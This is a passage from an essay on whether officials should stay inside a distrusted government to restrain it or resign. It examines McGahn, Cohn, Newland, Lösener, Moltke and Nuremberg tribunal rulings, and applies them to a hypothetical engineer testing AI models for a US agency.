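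### What the public learns when officials go quietly

Critics of quiet exit can point to Wilmshurst, a specialist who believed that her country was about to commit a crime. The public could not read her reasons until two years into the war. Chris Fall did not explain his departure from CAISI in July 2026, and outsiders still do not know whether it was connected to the halt in publication.

Defenders reply that ministers will stop confiding in officials if they expect them to disclose what they were told. Robert Armstrong put great weight on this, and wanted officials to behave so that future ministers of any party could trust them. Ministers who don't trust their officials may fill senior posts with people chosen for loyalty, and lose the candid advice the convention is supposed to provide.

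The Home Office is a small test of this fear. After Rutnam's resignation, Thomas, in *The consequences of Philip Rutnam’s dramatic resignation from the Home Office*, expected observers to watch whether new permanent secretaries could speak truth to power. Two years later, Rutnam's successor refused to vouch for the value of Patel's flagship policy and required her to approve it in writing. In this case a public resignation did not lead to a timid replacement, though one official at one department proves little.

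Defenders can also say that the public has other sources of warning. A direction reveals an official's doubts while she is still in her post. Employment law also protects some whistleblowers. A tribunal recently found that an official named Stewart reasonably believed it was in the public interest to give the BBC at least some of her information about the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. But a direction covers only a narrow set of doubts, as the Rwanda case showed, and an official who goes to the press may not know whether she was allowed to until a tribunal rules.

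The duty of secrecy covers official information, so an official who resigns quietly can usually still criticise a policy later if it is already public. Jones did this and revealed little beyond having warned ministers. An engineer who left CAISI could similarly say that the government should publish its evaluations, without describing any of them herself.

### When the harm is lawful

The convention applies only to lawful instructions, and officials often disagree about which instructions are lawful. Wilmshurst and her colleagues specialised in international law, but the attorney general, a member of the government, made the final decision. Rycroft's advisers found no legal bar to a policy that the Supreme Court later ruled unlawful.

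An act can also be lawful under domestic law and still break international law. The attorney general in 2020, Suella Braverman, argued that Parliament was free under British law to pass the Internal Market Bill even if it broke a treaty. In Prospect's *Jonathan Jones* (2021), Jones said this missed the point, because Britain would still be breaking its promises to other countries.

So little law governs AI that an official who refused only unlawful orders would refuse almost none, however dangerous she thought the results. Defenders of the convention would answer that Congress should pass a law if it wants CAISI's tests, and that testers have no right to fill gaps in the law themselves. Under Armstrong's rules she could still resign over a lawful order, so even he did not treat lawfulness as the only consideration.

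The democratic argument is weaker when voters cannot find out what the government is doing. They can hardly punish it for ignoring test results they have never seen. The convention partly addresses this problem, because British officials must not mislead Parliament, but an official can follow that rule while staying silent.

The case for serving any lawful government is also weaker when the harm would be permanent, because voting out the government responsible would not undo an engineered pandemic. This exception is more dangerous, since anyone convinced, rightly or wrongly, that a disaster is coming could use it to justify sabotage. The risk of permanent harm gives the engineer a much better reason to object early, insist on written instructions and resign than to pretend to carry out a policy while secretly blocking it.

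## Whether officials restrained the president in Trump's first term

Between 2017 and 2021, some of Donald Trump's senior appointees let him believe they would carry out an instruction and then did nothing, which the British convention forbids. People who approved called them guardrails, and their example is probably the best-known argument for staying in a government one distrusts.

The officials usually said to have restrained Trump are James Mattis, the defense secretary; John Kelly, the White House chief of staff; H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser; Gary Cohn, the chief economic adviser; and Don McGahn, the White House counsel. Mattis, whom Wittes had thought independent enough to push back, eventually resigned. Much of what the public believes about these officials comes from memoirs and anonymous interviews. Someone who served a president he distrusted has a motive to say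 he prevented something worse, and outsiders can hardly check a story about an order that was never issued. The evidence about McGahn is much better because federal investigators questioned him repeatedly.

### McGahn and the special counsel

In May 2017 Trump dismissed James Comey, the director of the FBI, which was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign. McGahn supported the dismissal. Attorney General Jeff Sessions had recused himself from the investigation, so Rod Rosenstein was acting in his place. On 17 May Rosenstein appointed Robert Mueller as special counsel to take it over. Trump complained that Mueller had conflicts of interest, including an old matter of golf club dues. Trump's advisers called these claims "ridiculous", according to Mueller's report, which the Department of Justice released in 2019.

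On 14 June the press reported that Mueller was investigating Trump himself for obstruction of justice. McGahn described what followed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Don McGahn* (2021). Trump called him twice at home, at least once on Saturday 17 June, and pressed him to tell Rosenstein that Mueller could not serve. McGahn had refused the same request in May. This time he said he would see what he could do, though he intended to do nothing and mostly wanted to get off the phone. In the second call Trump said that Mueller had to go and told McGahn to call back when he had done it. McGahn gave him the impression that he would. He then felt trapped because he did not know what he would say the next time, so he prepared to resign. Trump did not follow up, and McGahn stayed.

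McGahn's main reason was to protect Trump. He feared that Rosenstein would take the call as an order and resign, starting a chain of resignations like the one in 1973, when two leaders of the Justice Department left rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Richard Nixon. He also worried about becoming a witness and having to explain to Congress why the president's official lawyer was raising a complaint about golf dues. A president may forgive disobedience meant to protect him more readily than an attempt to save a policy he dislikes. An AI safety official who ignored an instruction could seldom claim to be protecting the president from the consequences of his own order.

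Other people also failed to carry out Trump's requests. Lawfare's *Full Text of the Mueller Report's Executive Summaries* describes a meeting on 19 June, two days after the Saturday call, at which Trump dictated a message for Corey Lewandowski, his former campaign manager, to deliver to Sessions. It told Sessions to limit Mueller to investigating interference in future elections. Trump asked about the message a month later. Lewandowski did not want to deliver it and passed it to Rick Dearborn, a White House official, who did not deliver it either. In February, K. T. McFarland, the deputy national security adviser, had declined to write a letter stating that Trump had not directed her former superior, Michael Flynn, to discuss sanctions with the Russian ambassador, because she did not know whether that was true.

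When the press reported the June calls in early 2018, Trump told White House officials to have McGahn dispute the story and create a record denying it. McGahn refused. Trump then pressed him in person, asking why he had told Mueller about the calls and why he took notes of their conversations, but McGahn refused again. McGahn had protected the special counsel's investigation, and it continued after he left the White House until Mueller finished in March 2019.

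McGahn gave Mueller's team at least four interviews. Neither these nor his House interview were under oath, but lying in any of them would have been a crime. His deputy, Annie Donaldson, recalled McGahn telling her that Trump had demanded he contact the Justice Department and do something McGahn did not want to do. Her recollection supports his account of the pressure more than his account of Trump's exact words, because he had not told her everything. Fortune (2019) reported that Mueller called him "a credible witness with no motive to lie or exaggerate". By 2021 McGahn was unsure which day the first call had taken place, and said his memory had been much clearer when Mueller's team interviewed him.

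Trump has denied telling McGahn to dismiss Mueller, writing in a message quoted in TribLive's *Trump disputes finding that he directed McGahn to seek Mueller's ouster* that he could have done it himself. McGahn told the committee that he understood the president disagreed with him, but that he had taken the second call to mean that Rosenstein must remove Mueller.

Even if McGahn remembered the calls correctly, he may not have prevented much. The Republican staff's lawyer suggested to him that many of the episodes in Mueller's report came to nothing and arose from a president's frustration, and McGahn said he did not disagree. Trump's failure to follow up supports the interpretation that he was venting and his staff knew when to ignore him. But McGahn also said that he and Trump had the same conversation repeatedly, and Trump dictated a message two days later and asked about it the next month,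 which someone who only wants to complain does not usually do. Trump probably did want to curb the investigation, but it is less clear whether he would have insisted on dismissing Mueller.

According to the Anchorage Daily News' *Former White House counsel elaborates on Mueller testimony in interview with Congress* (2021), the committee's Democratic chairman, Jerrold Nadler, said the testimony showed how close Trump had brought the country to a "point of no return", while Republican staff wrote that Trump had acted appropriately. McGahn had used the phrase more narrowly, to mean that once Rosenstein believed he had an order, he would have to remove Mueller or resign.

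Mueller wrote that Trump's efforts to influence the investigation mostly failed, "largely because the persons who surrounded the President declined to carry out orders". His examples include Comey, who did not end the investigation of Flynn after Trump said he hoped Comey could let it go. Trump dismissed Comey three months later, but that led to the appointment of Mueller, whose office took over the investigation, and Flynn was later convicted of lying to the FBI.

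### Cohn and the trade letters

The most famous story of an official restraining Trump comes from *Fear*, a 2018 book by the journalist Bob Woodward. In September 2017, according to the book, Cohn took a letter from Trump's desk so that Trump could not sign it. The letter would have ended the US free trade agreement with South Korea. Cohn reportedly told an associate, "I stole it off his desk", and said he had to protect the country. CNN (2018) reported that White House aides feared losing a secret programme that depended on South Korean cooperation and could detect a North Korean missile launch within seven seconds.

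Woodward reproduced the letter, and Fortune (2018) printed its text. It is a formal notice under the article that lets either side withdraw from the agreement, so somebody in the White House had prepared to end it. The letter cannot show that Trump was about to sign it, or that he forgot about it because it was missing. If he had remembered, he could have asked for another copy. The evidence for Cohn's part is a remark to an unnamed associate that makes Cohn look brave, which is much weaker evidence than an interview with federal investigators. Trump and his press secretary both disputed the book.

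Early news reports also differed over what Cohn took. *Bob Woodward’s Latest Book Reveals New Levels of Chaos* (Reints, 2018) said the stolen letter was about NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Bloomberg's *Cohn Lifted Papers Off Trump’s Desk to Stop Nafta Exit, Book Says* reported that Cohn had acted to stop withdrawal from both agreements.

The agreement with South Korea was still in force a year later, after Cohn had left. Either his intervention had a lasting effect or the agreement had been in less danger than he thought. He also opposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, but failed to block them and resigned in early 2018. Removing a paper can delay a decision that a president makes on impulse, but it does little to stop a policy he keeps asking for, especially if other advisers are glad to draft it.

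Cohn's method is also harder to defend than McGahn's. McGahn misled Trump at the end, but he had already told him several times that the call was a bad idea, so the president knew his lawyer's opinion. If Woodward's story is true, Cohn took a decision away from an elected president without telling him.

In each of these cases, the official restrained Trump by not acting. Mueller kept his job because McGahn did not make a phone call, and Sessions never received the message because Lewandowski and Dearborn did not pass it on. Inaction can only block an order to do something. In June 2026, the White House told CAISI's staff to stop publishing evaluations, so anyone who did nothing was obeying the order. An engineer who wanted to resist would have had to publish without permission, and her superiors would have noticed at once.

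### The Ukraine complaint

Clark compares two officials with far less power than McGahn or Cohn. One was an intelligence officer who learned in 2019 that Trump had made what Clark calls a corrupt phone call to the president of Ukraine, and that White House staff had hidden the record on a classified server. By then he could not stop the call, but he could try to make sure Congress heard about it.

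The officer first sent word through a colleague to a CIA lawyer. The agency's general counsel contacted White House lawyers, who began interviewing staff. One of these lawyers had hidden the record. When the officer found out, he feared a cover-up and approached an aide in Congress, who advised him to find a lawyer and see an inspector general. He wrote a seven-page summary and put the most sensitive material in a two-page classified appendix, which made the rest easier to release. He then gave both to the inspector general for the intelligence agencies under a law that sends "urgent concern" complaints on to Congress.

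The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, the third of any American president. Trump and Republicans in Congress retaliated against the officer, and Trump stayed in office. Clark still considers this a textbook example of effective resistance, because the officer found and used room to act that Congress had created. The case is also better documented than most stories of officials restraining Trump, because the officer complained in writing and other people could investigate his allegations without having to trust his account of himself.

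His first attempt followed the usual procedure but went wrong because it reached someone involved in the suspected wrongdoing. He succeeded only by taking a complaint about a single, checkable event to a watchdog outside his agency.

### Newland's change of mind

Erica Newland, Clark's other example, was a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which reviews executive orders and, by custom, must approve them before the president issues them. In *A Practitioner's Perspective on Complicity and Lesser Evils* (Newland, 2021), she explains that she stayed after the 2016 election because she dreaded who would replace her. She had read the arguments of Wittes, Hathaway, Luban and Arendt, and could not see how leaving would make anything better.

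In her first year she sought out the most troubling assignments because they offered the best chance to make a cruel proposal less cruel and more lawful. She argued with her politically appointed superiors and occasionally yelled at them, and they tolerated it. Her office even nominated her for a departmental award for distinguished service, which she and several colleagues received in October 2018 for their work on executive orders. The award made her wonder how much more she could have objected. She left that autumn, worried that her cynicism was turning into numbness, but still thanked trusted colleagues for staying.

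She changed her mind after the 2020 election. Trump's campaign went to court to overturn the result without skilled government lawyers or leading private ones, and judges from both parties rejected its claims. Newland concluded that she and her colleagues had spent years giving Trump the skilled legal help his campaign now lacked. In her view, they had made his orders easier for judges to accept by narrowing them and removing the plainest falsehoods. Her main example is the ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Government lawyers revised it twice, making it narrower and more technical each time, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version.

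Her argument can be put as a comparison of expected harms, here with invented figures. Suppose an order would do 10 units of harm if it took effect as drafted, and the courts would probably block it.

| Who revises the order | Harm if it takes effect | Chance that courts allow it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| A less skilled lawyer | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| A very good lawyer | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

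The very good lawyer removes two-fifths of the harm but still makes things worse, because her version is much more likely to survive in court. She would have to reduce the harm to 3.75 to break even with the unrevised order. But if the courts would have allowed the original 70 per cent of the time, its expected harm would be 7, and her revision would be a clear improvement. So narrowing an order is most likely to backfire when someone else would probably block the original.

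Newland had counted the harm she removed from each order, which belongs in *a* in the earlier formula for the value of staying, but she had overlooked her effect on whether the orders survived, which belongs in *h*. Before working on an order, an official in her position needs to ask what would happen to a bad draft.

Newland's evidence is weaker than her logic. In 2020 the campaign asked judges to overturn an election, and skilled lawyers might have lost those cases too. Judges usually give a president much more latitude over who may enter the country. Newland also assumes that the department could not have found competent replacements, although she had stayed partly because she expected her superiors to replace her if she left. If a replacement had revised the travel ban equally well, her resignation would have changed only her own part in it.

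Newland therefore argues for resigning together and early. In 2017 Trump had less support among Republican politicians than he later would, and the Supreme Court was less firmly conservative. She thinks a weaker president depends more on competent staff to look respectable, so resignations do him more damage. She exempts department staff whose work she thinks did not strengthen Trump, such as the lawyers working for Mueller or the inspector general and prosecutors of ordinary Medicare fraud.

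She also recognised that it would be hard to organise, because many of her colleagues had planned to spend their whole careers at the department. She suggested that law schools could help pay the salaries of graduates who resigned in the first year of an authoritarian-leaning government. Law firms could announce that they would question applicants closely about what they had done in office, and would not hold a poor reference from such a government against them.

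Clark thinks Newland was in a "defensive crouch", trimming orders that others had started, whereas the intelligence officer took the initiative. This is a little hard on Newland, who had no single hidden act to report and whose job was to revise proposals until they were lawful. But the comparison does explain why the officer's work could not help Trump as hers did, since he gave information to people who could act on it, while she improved documents before those people saw them.

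The CAISI engineer is somewhere between the two. Courts seldom review technical guidance on testing, so her four surviving tests would probably be a gain. But if a crude version with no tests would have provoked Congress to intervene, her careful draft could do what Newland feared the revised travel bans had done. She is closer to the intelligence officer when she accurately reports a dangerous result to people outside her office.

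### Whether the guardrails hid the danger from voters

Newland wrote that competent lawyers had created a "mirage of stability and respectability". If so, voters saw a more orderly government than Trump would have run without those lawyers, and judged him partly on his staff's work. A voter in 2020 could see that Mueller had finished his investigation and that the trade agreement with South Korea had survived, and might reasonably have concluded that warnings about Trump were exaggerated.

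The main episodes became public before the 2020 election. The press reported the calls to McGahn about seven months after they took place, *Fear* appeared a year after the date on Cohn's letter, and Mueller's full account came out in the spring of 2019. Voters therefore had access to this information when Trump lost in 2020 and when he won in 2024, though they may have given it little weight because officials had not carried out the orders.

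McGahn can be criticised for what he did after leaving. The House committee subpoenaed him in April 2019, but he followed Trump's instruction not to testify and did not answer its questions until June 2021, seven months after the election. He had already told Mueller what he knew, with Trump's permission, so the delay mostly deprived the public of a chance to hear him questioned. Officials who restrain a leader in private and never explain it afterwards leave voters much worse informed than McGahn did.

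### Loyalty after January 2025

A third interpretation is that officials did restrain Trump in his first term, but that he learned from this to appoint people who would not refuse him. Newspapers and Mueller named the people who had disobeyed him, and in 2018 an anonymous official boasted in print of a resistance inside the administration.

The Justice Department changed a great deal after Trump's first term. Newland knew of only one outright dismissal during her two years under Trump, that of the FBI's deputy director, and she received an award after yelling at her superiors. On 5 February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told the department's roughly 10,000 lawyers to advocate "zealously" for the United States. The New Republic's *The Attorney Who Refused to Help Trump Break the Law* interprets this as a demand that they advocate for Trump. The department later dismissed one of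 them, Erez Reuveni, after he admitted that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. In Stanford Law School's *When Government Lawyers Draw the Line*, Oyer, another former department lawyer, described her offence as refusing to recommend that a politically connected celebrity regain his gun rights. She lacked the information to judge whether it was safe.

*The Unraveling of the Justice Department*, by Bazelon and Poser, reports that the department has dismissed more than 200 career lawyers in Trump's second term and that thousands more have resigned. The department says it has replaced many of them. An official who objected as Newland did would now face a much greater risk and have fewer colleagues to support her.

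The dismissed lawyers were mostly career staff, whereas McGahn and Cohn were political appointees, so the dismissals are only indirect evidence of how Trump chose his senior staff. Dean Ball had to answer questions about the president's positions before he was hired, which is slightly better evidence, though McGahn could probably have predicted Trump's position on Mueller and would still have argued against it.

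Trump wanted loyalty before any officials restrained him, though. Eliot Cohen noticed this in November 2016, before Trump took office. On 27 January 2017, a week into his term, Trump told Comey over dinner that he needed loyalty. In his first term he may have mainly learned how to get it. He would have learned much the same from the special counsel's investigation and the impeachments even if Cohn had never taken a letter from his desk. He had already ordered Schedule F in 2020, and his allies had four years out of office to prepare for his return.

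If the guardrails did contribute, what McGahn and Cohn achieved left later officials with less room to act. This is a weak argument against what McGahn did, because if he had made the call, Mueller might have been removed in June 2017 and Trump would still have wanted loyal staff. It is a better reason for second-term officials not to rely on the same methods. The president has now seen appointees quietly ignore his instructions, and an appointee who tries it again has colleagues who are less likely to keep quiet about it.

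## Officials who claimed to restrain dictatorships from within

McGahn and Cohn risked little more than their jobs by resisting Trump, whereas officials who resisted Hitler could lose their lives. A few of those officials left detailed accounts of what they did, and Luban chose two of them, both lawyers, to test Arendt's argument that officials who obey a government support it. Bernhard Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which made German Jews second-class subjects, and later said he had narrowed them. Helmuth James von Moltke argued inside the German high command that the army should obey international law.

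### Bernhard Lösener

Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930. He later said he joined despite its hatred of Jews, because he thought it would end unemployment and street fighting. But in 1931 he gave a public speech on "Races and the Jewish Question", and boasted that it had led most of his 450 listeners to join the party. The historian Cornelia Essner, whom Luban cites, believes the speech got him his post as the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. Lösener said he was appointed by chance.

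According to Lösener's memoir, his superior telephoned late on 13 September 1935 and told him to fly to Nuremberg the next morning. Hitler wanted to announce race laws at the party rally, and nobody had drafted them. Lösener and his colleagues produced four versions in two days, and Hitler eventually chose the mildest. Historians doubt that the drafting was so improvised. Nobody has found the four drafts, and in June 1934 Lösener had attended a long debate about whether to criminalize sex between Jews and other Germans. He opposed the idea, but one of the Nuremberg Laws later adopted it.

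Lösener fought hardest over who would count as a Jew. A 1933 law had removed civil servants with one Jewish grandparent, and party radicals now wanted to count anyone with one Jewish great-grandparent. The decree that put the new laws into effect generally required three Jewish grandparents. Lösener estimated that his efforts had spared up to 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent. He also believed he had persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to exempt 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages from deportation to the death camps.

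Luban thinks these numbers are too high. Lösener counted people on registers, and an exemption on paper did not guarantee anyone's safety. Himmler may have had his own reasons for the exemption. Luban also has little doubt that if the regime had won the war, it would eventually have persecuted the people Lösener had protected.

Still, the narrower definition probably protected people for some years. Legal Tools' *Judgment*, an American tribunal's 1949 ruling on senior German officials, describes the dispute that followed the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where ministries discussed the "final solution". In March, a Foreign Office memorandum put the number of people with two Jewish grandparents at 70,000. Officials were still arguing about what to do with them, although the deportation of Jews from Berlin had begun the previous autumn. This supports Lösener's claim that the definition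 mattered, but not that he deserved most of the credit. Other civil servants also wanted a narrow definition, partly because they worried about Germany's foreign relations.

To defend people with two Jewish grandparents, Lösener drafted a letter proposing that the government sterilise them, and his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, signed it. Lösener later called the proposal a horrible compromise to save them from death, and said that he and Stuckart had first made sure that sterilising so many people was technically impossible. At first he seemed to be right, because the officials who met in March postponed the plan for lack of money, doctors and hospital beds. But by October, according to Legal Tools, they believed a simpler procedure was available, and they agreed that this group should choose between "voluntary" sterilisation and deportation.

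Shortly before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned that Germans had massacred deported Jews near Riga. He asked for a transfer and wanted the ministry to publicise the move widely so that people would not connect him with the killings. He continued his old work for another fifteen months before starting his new job. In 1944 he sheltered a fugitive from the plot to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo imprisoned him.

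Luban accepts the main points of this story but treats the memoir with suspicion. Lösener wrote it in 1950, when he had strong reason to defend himself. It appeared in 1961, after his death, because supporters of Hans Globke, a former colleague who was by then chief of staff to the West German chancellor, wanted to use it in Globke's defence. Lösener held his post for about ten years, but his memoir describes occasional battles over definitions and little of his other work. He also helped to write the decrees that enforced the laws and co-wrote an official commentary on them.

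Lösener was certain that a party zealot would have replaced him. Luban doubts this too, because Stuckart mostly sympathised with Lösener and might have replaced him with someone similar. In terms of the earlier formula for the value of staying, Lösener assumed that *s*, the harm a successor would prevent, was close to zero, and his account omitted much of *h*, the harm he helped to carry out.

### Helmuth James von Moltke

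Moltke came from one of Germany's most famous military families and never joined the Nazi Party. Before the war he practised law in a small Berlin firm that helped Jews and others leave the country. In 1939 he became a civilian adviser on international law in the Abwehr, the military intelligence service. Outside work he organised the Kreisau Circle, a secret group that planned how to rebuild Germany after Hitler. Luban concentrates on Moltke's official work, which consisted largely of raising objections.

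| Date | What Moltke opposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 1939 | A measure of economic warfare | He lost by 25 to 1, appealed to his chief and won two days later |
| March 1940 | Probably the shooting of French prisoners | He lost in the meeting, but Hitler issued an order that adopted his conclusion |
| April 1941 | An order for the Gestapo to assassinate the British ambassador to Switzerland | He headed it off |
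| September 1941 | A plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for each German soldier killed | He stopped it |
| November 1941 | A decree making German Jews abroad stateless | He delayed it, but the government issued it within three weeks |
| Autumn 1942 | Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos | His superior signed an objection, but the order stood |
| April 1943 | Forced labour for Dutch, Belgian and French civilians | He delayed it by ten days |

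Moltke often lost in a meeting and then went over his colleagues' heads. In March 1940 he asked to have his dissent recorded, and the matter went to an admiral, who agreed with him after five minutes and promised to tell Hitler so. Hitler's order arrived the next day. In November 1941 Moltke argued against 24 other officials in opposing the decree on citizenship, which had come from Lösener's own ministry. The man responsible for the subject asked him afterwards why he had bothered, since he could not change anything.

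Moltke thought even short delays were worth the effort. He wrote that the ten days he had gained in 1943 gave hundreds of thousands of people ten more days of normal life, and that such things still cheered him up.

Nearly all of this comes from Moltke's letters to his wife, Freya, who saved them and took them with her when she left Germany. They are better evidence than Lösener's memoir because Moltke wrote them at the time, often the day after a meeting, and reported his defeats as well as his successes. He had no court to persuade, though he may have wanted to impress his wife. The letters are much better evidence of what he persuaded his superiors to sign than of how the army then treated prisoners.

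Luban concludes that Moltke contributed nothing to German war crimes, because he spent his working life trying to prevent them. But he worked for an intelligence service that was helping Germany fight the war, and in October 1941 he called reports that the Red Army was weaker than feared "excellent news". Bilsky and Davidson raise the less direct problem that a department of respected lawyers checking whether the army obeyed international law may have reassured soldiers and the public that the army was not committing atrocities systematically.

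A diary entry partly supports this worry. Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen, a conservative who had hated Hitler from the beginning, wrote after the failed plot of July 1944 that men like Moltke had for years provided cover for rape and murder. He almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's legal work. If a well-informed opponent of the regime mistook Moltke for a supporter, many other Germans probably did too.

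By then Moltke was in prison for warning someone about an informer. The investigation of the July plot exposed the Kreisau Circle, and the regime executed him in January 1945.

### Luban's reasons to quit and conditions for staying

Luban considers four reasons why Lösener or Moltke should have resigned, and rejects each of them in these two cases.

- *The official can do no good by staying.* Both men saved lives, though perhaps fewer than they believed.
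- *Resigning in protest would do some good, for instance by inspiring others.* Luban finds no sign in the historical record that either man's resignation would have had this effect.
- *Staying will corrupt the official's judgment.* He thinks this can happen but did not happen to them.
- *Staying makes the regime look normal and contributes to other people's moral breakdown.* He thinks the lives they saved far outweighed this harm.

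His answer about protest is the least certain, because neither man tried it. Lösener kept working for months while he waited for a transfer, which tells us little about what a public resignation in 1935 might have done. Public protest was extremely dangerous, but leaving quietly was much less so. According to Luban, Lösener would have been out of work but not persecuted if he had resigned.

The answer about judgment is convincing for Moltke but less so for Lösener, who shared some of the party's aims from the start and believed in its pseudo-science of race. His opposition to persecution may have stayed firm, as Luban argues, but the compromises he would accept became much worse. In 1935 he defended laws that took away people's rights on the grounds that the alternatives were harsher, and a few years later he defended sterilisation on the same grounds.

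Bilsky and Davidson give a clearer example of failed judgment. Konrad Morgen, an SS judge, investigated corruption among concentration camp staff. When he discovered the gas chambers, he thought of telling the foreign press, but decided he could do more by staying and bringing corruption charges against the officers who ran them. The plan failed. He had also persuaded himself that the execution of 8,000 Soviet prisoners of war at Buchenwald was lawful. Morgen kept trying to enforce the law, but that law distinguished between authorised and unauthorised killing, and he came to accept the distinction.

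Luban drew his two conditions for staying from these cases. The official must constantly try to prevent some concrete evil, and must have enough allies to have room to act. Luban thinks Arendt is right that an official without allies should leave.

Both men had allies, but Moltke's were more useful. Lösener's superiors in the Interior Ministry mostly protected him, but the SS, which decided what happened to Jews, had no respect for the ministry or its lawyers. Weeks after the Nuremberg Laws, Hitler verbally ordered officials not to enforce a paragraph that Lösener had worked hard to include. Moltke had access to admirals who could put a case to Hitler. His family name also protected him, and the Abwehr kept its own staff files, which made it harder for the Gestapo to investigate him.

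An official therefore needs allies with some power over the decision she wants to change. Even with a sympathetic director and many colleagues who agree with her, the CAISI engineer could still be in Lösener's position if the White House can ignore them all. She would be closer to Moltke's position if one person on the National Security Council would take her memo to the president.

Moltke also created some of his own opportunities to act. He wrote that when one man took a stand, a surprising number of others followed, but somebody had to go first. Luban connects this to experiments by the psychologist Serge Moscovici and others, which found that a consistent minority could sway a majority. The experiments fit Moltke's career only partly, because he rarely won over a whole meeting and had more success persuading superiors one at a time.

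Some people could also do good without working for the government or drafting its laws. Bilsky and Davidson describe Ernst Fraenkel, a private lawyer who defended political prisoners in Nazi Germany. The Gestapo might seize a client whom a court had acquitted and send him to a concentration camp. An ordinary prison was safer, so Fraenkel sometimes advised clients to confess to things they had not done. He also wrote secretly about how the Nazi legal system worked and published a book about it abroad in 1941.

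Luban calls Lösener and Moltke unrepresentative because both are notable historical figures. The way their records survived makes them even less representative. Moltke's wife saved his letters, and Globke's supporters wanted people to read Lösener's memoir. An official who objected once in 1934 and then moved to a provincial tax office probably left no such record, and neither did one who stayed for ten years meaning to moderate something and never did. The missing cases could include quiet successes, but failures are probably more common among them, because people who believe they achieved something have more reason to write about it. The two cases show that an official could do some good under a murderous government, but they give almost no indication of how likely that was.

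The comparison is also harder because the regime was so extreme. A German official who resisted faced dangers that no American tester faces and had much less room to act, but he could save an identifiable person by getting one name off a list. A CAISI engineer who keeps a test in a document will probably never know whether she prevented a disaster or changed nothing.

### How courts judged the same defence

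After the war, American tribunals at Nuremberg tried several senior officials who said they had stayed to prevent something worse. Ernst von Weizsäcker had been state secretary of the Foreign Office from 1938 to 1943, second only to the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. Prosecutors charged him with helping to prepare aggressive wars and with crimes against humanity, among other offences. He said that he had only appeared to collaborate while secretly belonging to the resistance, and that he had stayed to keep its members in useful posts, pass them information and help negotiate a peace.

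The judges observed that even the guiltiest defendant could say he had meant "no" when he said "yes". They therefore looked for evidence from the time, and found a good deal on the question of war. In July 1938 Weizsäcker had told Ribbentrop that he did not believe Germany would win a war against the Western powers. Lord Halifax, the former British foreign secretary, testified in writing that British officials had regularly described Weizsäcker as an opponent of Nazi policy who used his post to hinder Ribbentrop. The tribunal initially convicted him only over the invasion of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. In December 1949 it reversed that conviction because he had neither helped to carry out the invasion nor deceived other governments about it (Military Tribunal IV, *United States v Weizsaecker*, 1949).

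Weizsäcker's defence failed over the deportation of Jews from France. In March 1942 Adolf Eichmann's office asked the Foreign Office whether it objected to sending 1,000 Jews to Auschwitz, and then about another 5,000. The Foreign Office replied that it had no objection, and Weizsäcker initialled the reply. He told the tribunal that the name Auschwitz had meant nothing at the time, that these people were already in danger as hostages in France, and that his office could not have stopped the deportation. The judges rejected this. He had read reports of the mass shootings in the East, so he knew what happened to Jews in the hands of the SS. It was also hard to explain why the SS had asked for his opinion if it made no difference.

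The tribunal believed his reasons for staying in office but held that they could only reduce his punishment. The judges reasoned that nobody may consent to murder because he hopes to remove the chief murderer later. They sentenced him to seven years in prison, then cut the sentence to five when they withdrew his conviction over Czechoslovakia.

One judge dissented over the deportations, arguing that the Foreign Office had no foreign-policy grounds to object and had merely acknowledged that. The majority replied that the Foreign Office was the only department responsible for telling the government whether an action broke international law, so Weizsäcker had a duty to say that the deportations did, even if Hitler would have ignored him.

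The same tribunal did not treat staying in office as a crime. The judges found it hard to understand how a decent man could keep working for a government after reading official reports of its massacres, but they did not convict Weizsäcker on that basis. They also rejected claims that defendants had acted under duress. They wrote that each defendant had said as little as he could, and that superiors would have removed anyone who constantly objected. Moltke's experience suggests that a persistent objector could sometimes keep his job for years, though few defendants were protected as he was.

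Franz Schlegelberger, the senior civil servant in the Justice Ministry, ran it as acting minister until he resigned in 1942. At his trial, he said he had stayed because Himmler's police were trying to take over the courts' work and a worse man would replace him if he left. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal found "much truth" in this. Under his successor, Otto Thierack, the police did take over much of that work and murdered untold thousands of Jews and political prisoners.

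The tribunal convicted Schlegelberger anyway. To keep Hitler's favour and hold off the police, he had let the ministry become a means of killing Jews and Poles and crushing political opposition. He also did smaller favours, such as quashing the case against a man named Klinzmann in December 1941. Himmler thanked him and promoted Klinzmann in the municipal police. The judges thought that the courts' killings had prepared the way for the larger killings by the police, and that Schlegelberger had resigned too late. In their view, he was right about his successor but had helped make it possible for that successor to do so much harm.

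Stuckart, Lösener's superior, was a defendant in the same trial as Weizsäcker. Lösener testified for the prosecution, but Luban thinks his testimony probably helped Stuckart more than it hurt him. The tribunal convicted Stuckart but sentenced him only to the three years and ten months he had already spent in custody.

No AI tester is likely to face a request like Eichmann's, but other officials might well ask her whether she objects to something. Suppose another agency asks CAISI whether it objects to the use of a model that failed her tests. She might be tempted to let this one pass and save her influence for a more important dispute. But the agency could then show anyone who asked a statement from the government's own experts that they had no objection.

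## Hidden resistance by career officials and the reaction to it

When Moltke disagreed with his colleagues, he usually told them. Officials can also appear to accept a decision and then delay it, put little effort into it, or leak documents to people who might stop it. Rosemary O'Leary, a professor of public administration, calls this "guerrilla government". Her definition covers public servants who work against their superiors' stated or implied wishes. She came across the practice as a manager in a state environmental agency, when her boss told her to dismiss her most creative employee for leaking data and working secretly with environmental groups.

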